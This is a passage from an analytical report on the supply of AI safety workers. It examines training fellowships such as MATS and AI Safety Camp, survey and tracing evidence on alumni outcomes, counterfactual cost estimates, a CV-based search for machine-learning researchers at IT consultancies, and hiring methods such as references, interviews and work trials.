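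Outsiders can't see how good an employer's second choice is, and employers have a reason to tell a favourite candidate that they have no second choice. Irving ends his essay by inviting experienced research directors to take his old job, and he has an interest in persuading them because he will still advise AISI. Benton also has an interest when he argues for independent checks from the organisation he is about to join. Their argument is strongest for senior posts like Irving's. An institute may have only one or two such posts and few qualified applicants, while a lab that loses a senior researcher usually has colleagues who can take over much of the work.

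## Do training programmes produce the people who are missing?

If higher pay mostly moves experts between employers, the field also has to train new ones. Several programmes now do this, and most people who complete the best-known one seem to stay in AI safety. It is much harder to find out how many would have joined the field without it.

### From first course to first job

Suppose a software engineer reads about the risks from AI and decides to work on them. She takes an introductory course in the evenings, then spends a month at a technical bootcamp. Next she joins a part-time research project, which helps her get a place on a full-time fellowship. She finishes the fellowship with a paper and a reference, and starts applying for jobs.

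BlueDot Impact's courses belong to the first stage. In November 2026, BlueDot was taking applications for a course on strategy for advanced AI and another on governing frontier AI, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of routes into the field. Courses like these can teach the main arguments and help people decide whether to go further. Their effect on careers is hard to trace because so much else happens before anyone offers the participants a job.

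ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London for engineers who want to move into alignment. Applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, and it publishes its whole curriculum, so people who don't get a place can work through the material on their own.

Part-time projects such as SPAR's let people try research before they leave a job or a degree. At AI Safety Camp, each team works with a mentor for a few weeks and writes up its findings. Arb Research, a consultancy that studied the camp, reports that it grew from 32 participants in its fourth round to 130 in its ninth. The organisers proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, or $600 to $3,000 per person for about 100 participants.

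The later programmes support people while they train or do research full time. cleverhack lists these terms for late 2026.

| Programme | Length | Place | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000, food, office space, help with travel |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK | A stipend, meals, transport, visa costs |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $1,250 a week, meals, housing or a housing allowance, $2,000 a week for computing |
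| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month and a computing budget |
| MATS residency | 6–24 months | Berkeley, London or Washington, partly remote | $155,000–285,000 a year |

MATS is the largest of the fellowships. It looks for motivated people with technical ability, research potential or experience of running things, and says previous work in AI safety helps but isn't necessary. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80 per cent of them succeed. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people took part between late 2021 and September 2026 and produced more than 220 research papers.

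While raising money for 2026, MATS told donors that each additional fellow cost $40,800. The 12-week stipend and full computing allowance alone total $39,000, before housing and meals, so fellows probably leave some of the allowance unspent. The figure presumably excludes the funded extension. It also excludes mentors' time, which may be the scarcest resource a fellowship uses.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is harder to enter, offering places to about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. A lab that runs its own fellowship can watch people work for months before deciding whether to hire them. This avoids the difficulty of judging strangers, but only for the few dozen people admitted.

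In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work, and guessed that several hundred people complete one each year. In November, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was recruiting for summer 2027 fellowships in London and Washington. One of its London tracks is for people who work in communications, policy, operations or programme management. Horizon's fellowship places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks.

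Even a good fellowship doesn't always lead straight to a job. In 2024 MATS followed up 36 people who had continued into its extension. Within five months of leaving, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a PhD, and 17 per cent had not found a job.

### Do 80 per cent of MATS alumni work on AI safety?

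MATS reports that 80 per cent of people who finished its programme before 2025 now work on AI safety, which is the best-known result from any of these programmes. It also reports that 10 per cent have founded organisations or teams in the field.

An earlier survey gave nearly the same share. In 2024 MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes what they were doing, and 78 per cent of those who replied said they were working on alignment. But only 72 people replied, or 46 per cent of the alumni, so about 85 did not. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 85 worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. People with good news about their careers are probably more willing to fill in a survey about them, which suggests the true share is below 78 per cent.

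In a comment under the survey, MATS said it was also separately tracing where each person worked, mostly from public information. The 80 per cent figure probably comes from that search. MATS doesn't seem to have published a full account of how it did the search or how many alumni it couldn't find. Tracing people is better than surveying them because someone who ignores a questionnaire may still have a staff page or a LinkedIn profile, but whoever does the tracing has to decide which jobs count.

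The result depends heavily on which kinds of work are counted as jobs. The 78 per cent in the 2024 survey included 49 per cent who were employed or had internships and 29 per cent who were doing independent research. Some independent researchers do excellent work, but they don't fill an employer's vacancy, and many depend on grants that last only a few months. One, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, wrote, "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me."

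MATS has also described the work in different ways. In the announcement for a later programme, it said that the 80 per cent worked on "AI safety/security". By September 2026 it said on its website that 75 per cent of alumni worked in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The lower figure apparently also covers recent fellows, some of whom will still have been studying or looking for work, so it need not mean that people are leaving the field.

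MATS appears to define work in AI safety broadly. If 75 per cent of all 631 participants work in the field, that is about 470 people, or between a quarter and a half of the 1,000 to 2,000 FTEs estimated earlier for the whole world. It would be surprising if one programme, even an important one, had trained that much of the field. The MATS figure probably includes many doctoral students, independent researchers and security staff whom McAleese's lists leave out.

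In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, and also found that about 80 per cent stayed in the field. He could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who had left AI safety might well leave it out. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and he warned readers to treat the results as a rough guide. Zurek doubted that the share for all such fellowships was much above 80 per cent and thought it could easily be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

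A newer survey of MATS alumni is inconclusive. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and an analysis published in 2026 covered 106 of them. Its table implies that about 95 per cent were at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters must have been counted as both. But its text gives a range of 50 to more than 80 per cent for AI safety organisations. According to the analysis, the survey results should be treated as an upper limit because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

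The claim about founders is also imprecise. MATS has written both that 10 per cent founded "orgs or teams" and that 10 per cent co-founded active start-ups, but a team inside an existing company is not a new employer. Three alumni who start one organisation together also count as three founders. Still, the examples are real organisations that hire people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because the fellowship let the founders get to know one another's work before committing.

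### How many would have entered the field anyway?

A programme should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what its participants go on to do and what they would have done without it. Even a perfect count of alumni would not measure this.

Suppose a programme spends $40,000 on each of 100 participants, and 80 of them get jobs in AI safety. That is $4 million in total, or $50,000 per job. But if 50 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the programme has added only 30 workers, at about $133,000 each. The next table changes only the number who would have entered anyway.

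| Would have entered anyway (invented figures) | Workers added | Cost of each added worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $50,000 |
| 20 | 60 | $67,000 |
| 50 | 30 | $133,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $400,000 |

A selective programme may have a higher share of participants who would have entered the field anyway, because it picks applicants who already have the skills and the commitment. It could have excellent alumni and still add few people to the field.

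The programme may also help the other 50. If it gets each of them into the field six months sooner, that adds 25 years of work. This is useful, but 30 new workers who each stay for five years would add 150. However, some of the 30 may take jobs that other applicants would have done just as well. If 20 of them do, the programme has added only ten people, at $400,000 each. This is a bigger problem for junior posts, which attract many good candidates, than for posts that would otherwise stay empty.

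In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", which is weak evidence of an effect, and the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong. One person said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all without MATS, and wasn't sure that the change was for the better. Another thought they would have become a stronger engineer by staying in their old job.

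In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents said MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job ahead of another, although it also helps employers identify good candidates.

Kidd of MATS has argued that without such programmes, junior researchers would have to apply for their own funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He said some would manage this and others would give up. He agreed that an independent analysis of the effect would be better than one by MATS.

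### Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research made the most serious attempt to measure a programme's counterfactual effect. It concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of AI Safety Camp's participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

The researchers traced 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp and looked up what they had published. They found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety research without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

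Arb Research also surveyed past participants and received 24 replies, from about a tenth of everyone who had attended. Four people called the camp pivotal in starting their work on alignment, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Four out of 24 is 17 per cent, but if the camp changed no careers among those who didn't reply, the share falls to 1.6 per cent. Arb Research trusted the tracing more than the survey and settled on the tracing's range of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence.

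The cost depends on the camp's budget as well as on this share.

| Yearly budget, with 100 participants | Cost per new researcher if 10% are new | If 5% are new | If 1.6% are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

Arb Research's headline range uses the two middle estimates and leaves out $6,000 and $60,000. The last column uses Arb's most cautious survey figure, which is probably too low because some of the people who didn't reply must have benefited.

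With only 101 people, a result of eight is consistent with a true share anywhere between about 4 and 15 per cent. A more basic weakness is that someone had to judge what each person would have done without the camp. A student with no publications who signs up for a research camp might have started a research career anyway. However, the method also misses anyone who moved into policy, operations or engineering and never published a paper.

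The study was not fully independent. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and Holton and Yagudin disclose in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. The study names Leech as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp, according to one of its organisers. Holton wrote that he had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised to find several clear examples.

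Arb Research compared the cost of AI Safety Camp with the cost of paying people to learn by themselves. Long-Term Future Fund grants for this averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every such grant produced a new researcher, the camp would probably be cheaper per researcher. But someone may attend the camp and then live on a grant for a year, and both funders could claim the same researcher. Clay's data contain nine links between AI Safety Camp and MATS, 13 between SPAR and MATS and seven between ARENA and MATS. Adding up the programmes' reported results would therefore count some people two or three times.

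The value of a new researcher depends on how long they stay and how good their work is. Holton later assumed ten years of good research per person, which at $30,000 per researcher gives 333 years of research per million dollars. If each person does only two years, because they leave or because AI systems take over much of the work, the figure falls to 67 years. Nobody has assessed the quality of the research, and Arb Research deliberately did not try.

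A past participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, guessed that MATS had more impact but cost about 50 times as much. The published costs give a ratio of between 14 and 68. Even if every MATS place produced an additional worker, the cost per additional worker would be higher than Arb Research's estimate for the camp. MATS may still be the better choice, because its fellows are usually much closer to being ready for a job.

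### Comparing fellows with rejected applicants

Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would improve on these estimates, but no programme seems to have published such a comparison. Arb Research looked for counterfactual estimates for programmes like MATS and found none.

MATS already has much of what it would need to compare applicants who received offers with those on its waiting list. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the list. If 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second were working in AI safety two years later, the difference of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. One cohort would therefore be enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely, and combining several cohorts would give a more precise estimate.

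The comparison would be unfair if the people with offers were simply stronger. MATS (2026) gives some evidence that the difference is modest. Information from application forms explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in the marks mentors later gave fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' marks. This result covers only people who were admitted, so a very low score might still be a good reason to reject someone. But among applicants near the cut-off, luck probably plays a large part in who gets an offer.

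Many rejected applicants also enter the field by another route. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in the same round had applied to MATS before, and others will have gone to different programmes. Comparing MATS participants with rejected applicants would therefore show how much better MATS is than people's next-best option, which is what a donor deciding whether to expand MATS needs to know. Measuring what all the programmes achieve together would require a different study, because their applicants overlap so much.

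### Training juniors when seniors are scarce

Employers are short of people who can lead research, but most programmes produce people who still need supervision. Zurek expects demand for junior staff to fall further as AI improves, and thinks new programmes would be most useful if they aimed at more senior people or at posts that employers still can't fill. In 2023 MATS itself said that one of the "real and important concerns" about growing the field too fast was the risk of producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs.

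A 12-week fellowship is only a small part of the supervised work that turns a junior researcher into a senior one. The extension and the new residency, which takes up to 30 people a year, deal with the problem more directly. MATS also drew six recommendations for training programmes from its interviews with employers in late 2025. One was to have mentors assess fellows against a common standard, which would help employers compare people they have never met. Others were to place fellows directly in policy work and to give them access to production code.

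MATS fellows are older than the word "junior" suggests. The typical fellow in summer 2024 was 27, and 12 of the 90 had completed a PhD. But low stipends may keep more experienced people away. In 2023 MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 and then to $30, after a survey in which 85 per cent of alumni said they would accept $30. Kidd argues in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that fellowships should pay less than internships at technology companies, because people who accept a lower salary show that they care about the work. But the survey of alumni left out people who never applied. An engineer with children and a mortgage may care as much as a recent graduate and still be unable to live on $1,250 a week.

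Programmes have also favoured researchers over generalists, who run operations, manage programmes or start organisations. Zurek points out that most newcomers use a fellowship to learn about the field and prove their commitment to employers. Since fellowships select for research skills, generalists often have to rely on personal connections instead. Even students who organise university AI safety groups mostly hope to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better.

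Training programmes are starting to recruit for roles other than junior research. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, Astra has one for field-builders, and GovAI's London track takes operations staff. These tracks are too new to have a record. If their graduates fill posts that have been open for months, the tracks will do more to ease the shortage than training another group of junior researchers could.

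### Programmes in a few expensive cities

Nearly all the well-known full-time programmes are in London, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. MATS can sponsor visas and ARENA pays visa costs, which removes some of the obstacles for people from other countries. But this support doesn't help someone who can't leave a family or a job for three months, or whose visa application fails.

Remote programmes reach more people. The three rounds of AI Safety Camp that Arb Research studied were entirely online. MATS accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases. It has reason to want people in the same building, since 82 per cent of its alumni said their fellow participants were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, while 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. Many also found collaborators at MATS. Remote training can teach the same material, but it probably gives people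 fewer of the connections that help them get hired.

Training centres in more countries would have both advantages if they could find mentors. They would be especially useful in places with many good machine-learning researchers but few organisations working on safety.

### Using up senior researchers' time

Senior researchers who mentor fellows have less time for research and for supervising colleagues. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of fellows at MATS nearly doubled, from 63 to about 120, while the number of mentors rose fivefold, from 20 to about 100.

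The total time mentors spend is probably acceptable. If each fellow takes three hours of a mentor's time a week, 120 fellows use 4,320 hours in 12 weeks, or about two and a half years of one person's work. A programme that added even a handful of researchers who stayed in the field would soon make up for that. Mentors also recover some of this time immediately, because fellows often work on the mentor's own questions and research managers take over some of the planning. Mentors seem to find the work worthwhile, since 115 people applied to mentor for summer 2025.

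The calculation looks worse if the fellows would have entered the field anyway, or if the mentors are too busy to be useful. Alumni in the 2024 survey said the least helpful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. A programme that grows by signing up reluctant or overworked mentors may therefore produce more alumni but few additional capable researchers.

### Supplying staff who speed up AI development

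Someone who learns to run experiments on language models for safety research can use the same skills to make the models more powerful. Critics worry that fellowships train staff for the companies whose products they consider dangerous.

Estimates of the share of alumni working on AI capabilities vary with the method. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4 per cent) did so. MATS had first reported 7 per cent by mistake, and including two late replies would have made the figure 4.1 per cent. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the alumni he traced worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. MATS's longer-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent of alumni work on safety, that ratio means 10 per cent work on capabilities.

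Supporters reply that each extra person makes more difference in safety because the field is much smaller. If 80 out of 100 alumni went into safety and ten into capabilities, the 80 would enlarge a safety field of 1,000 to 2,000 people by 4 to 8 per cent. The ten would add about 0.002 per cent to CSET's count of American AI developers. Most of those developers don't work on frontier models, so that figure understates the programmes' effect on frontier capabilities work. But even if only 5,000 people worked on frontier models, ten more would add just 0.2 per cent.

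Some of the ten might have built AI products anyway, in which case the fellowship did no harm by training them. People also disagree about which jobs count as safety, so headcounts can't settle the argument. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also gives the company a better product to sell. People who think such work mainly speeds up development would move many alumni from the first group to the second.

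Programmes can reduce the risk by choosing people who care about preventing harm. One fellow who attended MATS twice suggested testing applicants on the basic arguments about AI risk. But applicants could easily prepare for such a test, and mentors who need an experiment finished may prefer a skilled engineer to someone who knows the arguments. Alumni's jobs several years later would be better evidence of their motives, provided the programmes publish how many alumni they traced and which jobs they counted as safety work.

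## What else have organisations tried in order to find experts?

Training newcomers takes years, so some organisations have looked for people who already have most of the skills but use them elsewhere. The most thorough search covered IT consultancies, which do technical work for other businesses. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated that 403 of these firms employed about 1,121 people with strong skills in machine-learning research. That would be at least half as many people as work on AI safety worldwide. But the 80 per cent interval runs from 252 to 3,165, and the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

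### Counting researchers from their CVs

In the summer of 2025, Schons and colleagues looked for people who could train a small language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why a model was misbehaving. They compiled a list of 2,121 organisations from personal contacts, web searches, a business database and the affiliations of authors at machine-learning conferences. They kept the 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning consultancy, which together had about 3.27 million employees.

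Schons and colleagues combined six automatic methods of finding these people. Three were keyword searches on LinkedIn, and three were language models that accepted or rejected each of about 250,000 CVs. To measure how often the methods were wrong, two people rated 585 CVs by hand and identified 153 researchers. The statistical model used to combine the six results allowed for several methods making the same mistake.

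The combined method recognised 79 per cent of the researchers in the test and wrongly accepted 7.4 per cent of everyone else. That is respectable for a test on 585 CVs. Among 3.27 million people, though, a 7.4 per cent error rate would produce about 240,000 false researchers, so simply counting the people accepted would be useless. The model also had to assume how common researchers were at firms of each size. Bayes' theorem combines that assumption with the verdict:

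odds after the verdict = odds before × (share of researchers accepted ÷ share of others accepted)

The fraction in brackets is about 10.7. The next table treats the combined verdict as a simple yes or no. (The full model gives more weight to someone whom all six judges accept.)

| Size of firm | Assumed share of researchers | Chance that an accepted person is a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 staff | 10% | 54% |
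| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The same CV therefore counts for about 50 times as much at a small firm as at a giant one. Giant firms probably have fewer researchers per employee, but nobody knows whether the right share is 0.1 or 0.3 per cent. The 20 largest firms employ most of the people in the study and supply 401 of the estimated 1,121 researchers, with an interval from 57 to 1,474.

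Schons and colleagues also tried the method on companies whose staff are better known, and it badly underestimated the number of researchers at Anthropic. It estimated that only nine of the company's 2,000 employees were machine-learning researchers, although McAleese had counted 40 people there in technical safety alone. The estimate relied on keyword counts because the language models had not processed the CVs of Anthropic's staff. The method used an assumed share of researchers, 1 per cent of staff, and halved the result because keyword-only estimates had been too high at other firms. For a company of 2,000, those two steps alone give ten researchers, almost the same as the final estimate.

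Schons and colleagues attribute the low estimates to unread CVs and to assumptions designed for consultancies. Unread CVs can't be the whole explanation, because the language models did read CVs from OpenAI. Each model accepted between 397 and 845 people there, yet the final estimate was 96 researchers out of 6,500 staff. The method probably undercounts researchers wherever they are common. That matters less at an ordinary consultancy, but the estimates for Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services also come from keyword counts.

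The pool is also smaller than it looks. The 403 "consultancies" include Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop their own language models, the search company Yandex, the chip-maker Cerebras and the data company Scale AI. These five account for about 213 of the 1,121 researchers, and most of those 213 are presumably already busy building AI.

### Testing the firms

Schons and colleagues got clearer results from a practical test. They approached 97 firms, 57 of which were not among the 403, and made contact with 47. Twenty firms applied, 12 withdrew or were turned down, and the other eight did a paid trial in July and August 2025.

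Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people for three days to work on unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. They had to adapt an existing method so that it removed the knowledge in stages, add it to a research codebase and write up the results. Two machine-learning researchers marked the work, with 40 per cent of the marks for technical correctness and 25 per cent for careful, repeatable experiments.

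Three firms scored above 90 per cent and received a full recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50 and 70 per cent and received a conditional recommendation, and three failed. AI agents scored only 30 to 40 per cent on the same task, but they used models from August 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then.

Five of the eight consultancies passed, which is compatible with a true pass rate from about 25 to 90 per cent. The eight were also far from typical, because they had applied for the work and got through both the application and an interview. No researchers from labs or universities did the task for comparison. Still, three consultancies scored above 90 per cent, which shows that some can do demanding work of this kind. Counting CVs could not have shown this.

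Even the best firms preferred to have someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, specify the results and take responsibility for the research agenda. Schons and colleagues call this person a "vision holder". In MATS's terms, consultancies can supply Iterators but still need a Connector. One senior researcher might direct a whole team, since the firm manages its own staff, but the trial was too short to show how much of the researcher's time that would take. Coefficient Giving, which funded the study, planned to pay for two-month projects after the trial, but Schons and colleagues do not report any results from them.

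Consultancies also have other customers. Small firms told the researchers they lacked spare capacity, and large ones wanted bigger contracts. Demand has probably grown since. Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* that Anthropic plans to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to put its AI to work in businesses. Accenture, Capgemini and Deloitte, all on Schons and colleagues' list, already have engineers in the programme. Safety organisations will be competing with that work to hire these firms' best machine-learning staff.

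### Helping people change careers

Experienced lawyers or operations directors who want to work on AI safety need to know which organisations could use them and to meet the people who hire, but they may not need a long course. *what 27 ai safety generalists are building this summer*, a forum post about a three-month residency in Berkeley, describes several attempts to help. One is the Lateral Workshop, three funded days of talks and individual conversations for mid-career and senior professionals, planned for September 2026. Its organisers say that such people know few insiders and risk their income and reputation by changing careers. They also tell participants about grants that cover the transition, and promise support afterwards.

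The Longitude DC Intensive, another project in the post, planned to bring 15 technical people who already work on AI safety to Washington for eight days to learn how American policy work is done and meet people who do it. This could help with the shortage of staff who understand both technology and government, though eight days can't replace the government experience employers ask for. A third project invited 40 of the world's best competitive debaters to a weekend on AI safety, hoping some would join the field.

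The post describes these projects while they were still under way, so it gives no results. A useful start would be to count the participants who took a safety job within a year and check whether they had already been applying for one.

The Anthropic Residency requires a much larger commitment from both sides. It lasts six weeks, three months or six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, the same range Anthropic advertised for an alignment researcher in 2026. Professors, technical founders and senior engineers can therefore try safety research without living on a trainee's stipend. Anthropic points out that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. It argues that senior people from quantitative fields often already know how to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing, and lack only an understanding of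 frontier AI.

If that is right, the residency could produce research leads much faster than a fellowship for beginners. But judgement may not transfer so easily. A physicist's sense of which experiments are promising comes partly from years of watching physics experiments fail. The residency will not test very well whether such judgement transfers, because residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have already outlined. Applications for this round closed on 22 November 2026, so there are no results yet. Anthropic cites the research its earlier fellows have published, but those fellows were newcomers in a programme for newcomers, so their work does not show whether experienced researchers can apply their judgement in a new field.

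Anthropic also recruits from other fields. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises four-month places, at $100,000 to $167,000, for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Fellows test and improve how well Claude, the company's AI model, reasons about questions in their subject that have no single checkable answer. Some of this work could help with safety, but much of it would also make Claude a better product.

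### Routes for security professionals

Security specialists can contribute sooner, because protecting an AI company's systems resembles work they already do. cleverhack lists M3 as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. The forum post about the Berkeley residency, where M3 began, calls M3 a "mentorless matching platform" for AI security. M3 is too new to show whether experienced people can do useful projects without a mentor. If they can, it would add experts without taking time from senior people already in the field.

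*Heron AI Security Fellowship* advertises a four-month remote programme in which experienced cybersecurity professionals work in small teams with expert advisers. *AI Security Fellowship*, a very similar listing that may be for the same programme, describes the work as part-time. A remote, part-time programme would suit someone with a family and a good job much better than three months in Berkeley. Neither listing reports outcomes.

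Some projects need an expert's knowledge for only a short time. The SL5 Task Force is working out how to build data centres that could withstand an attack by a foreign state. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the task force brought together more than 100 security specialists from frontier labs, American intelligence agencies and elsewhere. They have produced a first standard, and the team is building prototypes with the labs. No single employer could have hired all those specialists, and probably none needed to. But it is easier to get temporary help with a standard than to find someone to guard a data centre every night.

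Maintainers of open-source software need more continuous help. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes the Security Engineers in Residence programme, which began in May 2026 and places engineers with projects such as Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega pays for them through grants to the organisations behind the software. The engineers check reports of flaws before passing them on, then help to write and release the repairs, all of which can overwhelm volunteers.

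### Secondments and academic grants

On a secondment, someone works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns to their usual employer. Secondments could suit a government institute that can't match private salaries, especially if the usual employer keeps paying part of the person's wage. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, which can be extended by up to two more.

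The Act does not cover ordinary companies, which employ most of the people with experience of frontier models. Borrowing an expert from a frontier lab would also create a conflict of interest, because the expert might test a model made by their employer or a competitor. An institute could give lab staff other work, such as building general testing tools, but would lose some of the benefit of their inside knowledge. When a secondment ends, the institute loses the expertise unless colleagues have learned enough to continue the work.

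A research grant lets an academic work on safety without leaving their university or moving to London or San Francisco. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to Carnegie Mellon is one example. Professors already know how to supervise and have doctoral students who need projects, so a grant to the right professor can add supervision capacity as well as one researcher's time.

Funders who give academics grants for AI safety have difficulty telling new safety work from old work under a new name. A professor who studies how to make image classifiers more reliable could relabel the project as AI safety and spend the grant on students who would have done the same work anyway. To measure the effect of its grants, a funder could compare the later publications of academics who narrowly won one with those of academics who narrowly missed out.

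Academics may also lack access to the most advanced models, and money alone does not always fix this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a programme for researchers and practitioners from outside OpenAI, who may work remotely. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI's staff, and must produce substantial work such as a paper or a dataset. But they cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, so they still cannot do research that depends on seeing inside its models.

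### Why employers rely on references

When choosing among candidates, managers prefer people they or a trusted colleague have worked with. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

A reference is more useful when the employer knows the referee, because the employer can compare the candidate with people the referee has recommended before. If a research lead has recommended six people to an employer over the years, the employer knows how those six turned out and what the lead means by "excellent". A hospital director moving into AI safety may have 20 years of outstanding references, but nobody in the field can interpret them. Employers have the same problem with a reference for a researcher in Nairobi whose supervisor has never met anyone at a safety organisation. Relying on familiar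 referees therefore excludes many of the people the workshops and residencies are trying to attract.

More systematic methods can help with strangers, though none is very accurate. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers in the same way. In a work sample, candidates do a task from the job. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens reviewed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict performance at work in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Studies can normally observe only the people an employer hired, so researchers adjust their results to estimate how a method would work on all applicants. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier adjustments had often been too large, and calculated lower figures.

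| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance that the better scorer of two is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the correlations, assuming that scores and performance are normally distributed. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time, so an unstructured chat adds little. These averages cover many occupations, and a method may do better or worse for AI safety research. With a correlation of 0.42, scores explain about 18 per cent of the variation in performance, which is within the range MATS found for its application forms.

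A trusted colleague's opinion is probably more accurate than any of these, but it is available for far fewer people. If an employer chooses from ten people its staff know, using opinions that correlate at 0.6 with later performance (an invented figure), its pick will on average be 0.92 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If it instead gives structured interviews to 100 strangers who are as good on average, its pick will be 1.05 standard deviations better. With unstructured interviews the figure drops to 0.48, and the employer would do better to ask its staff.

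However, interviewing a hundred people for an hour each would take a senior researcher two and a half weeks, while asking colleagues about ten people might take an afternoon. An organisation whose senior researchers have no time to spare may choose references for that reason alone. It could reduce the interviewing by having other staff score a short written task first, so that the senior researcher interviews only the best ten.

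### Work trials and supervisors' reports

Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, mainly to find out who works well in a particular organisation, with research output as a secondary aim. They thought this would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does. Only three such trials fit into the 12 weeks of a MATS fellowship, so the rest of the gain would have to come from running more trials at once, perhaps with less supervision for each.

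Other employers wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows. Both groups could be right, because a four-week trial would suit an engineering post better than a research lead's. Four weeks is probably enough to see whether an engineer writes sound code and asks for help at the right time, but it is too short to see someone choose a research question, discover it was a poor choice and find a better one.

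Four-week trials also favour people who have four weeks free. A student can do one in the summer, but a security manager with a job would have to use most of a year's holiday or resign before knowing whether the trial would lead to an offer. METR's two-day trial excludes far fewer people. An employer that wanted a longer trial could offer ten paid Saturdays, or a contract for a small project to finish in the evenings.

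The least demanding proposal in MATS's second study is a standard report from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. If each report took an hour, mentors would spend 120 hours on a MATS cohort of 120 fellows, a small addition to the mentoring itself. Mentors want their fellows to find jobs, so the marks would probably rise over time. A programme could limit this by showing employers how each mentor had marked other fellows, and by comparing old reports with what the fellows later did.

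Talent Commons, a directory that the nonprofit Kairos is building, would let organisations share this sort of information. With applicants' consent, programmes and employers would add what they learned about each person, and other organisations could search it. MATS and Constellation are helping with an early pilot. A strong candidate who narrowly missed one job could then hear about another without needing personal connections. The danger is that a mistaken poor mark might follow someone to every employer in the field, whereas at present a person whom one assessor underrates can start afresh with the next.

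Reports and a directory will do little for people who have never been through a programme or a hiring round. For experienced outsiders, employers need to accept references from other fields and combine them with their own test. The Anthropic Residency does something like this. Its London advertisement, copied in Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), lists a recruiter's screening, a technical assessment, a discussion of research and finally a reference check.

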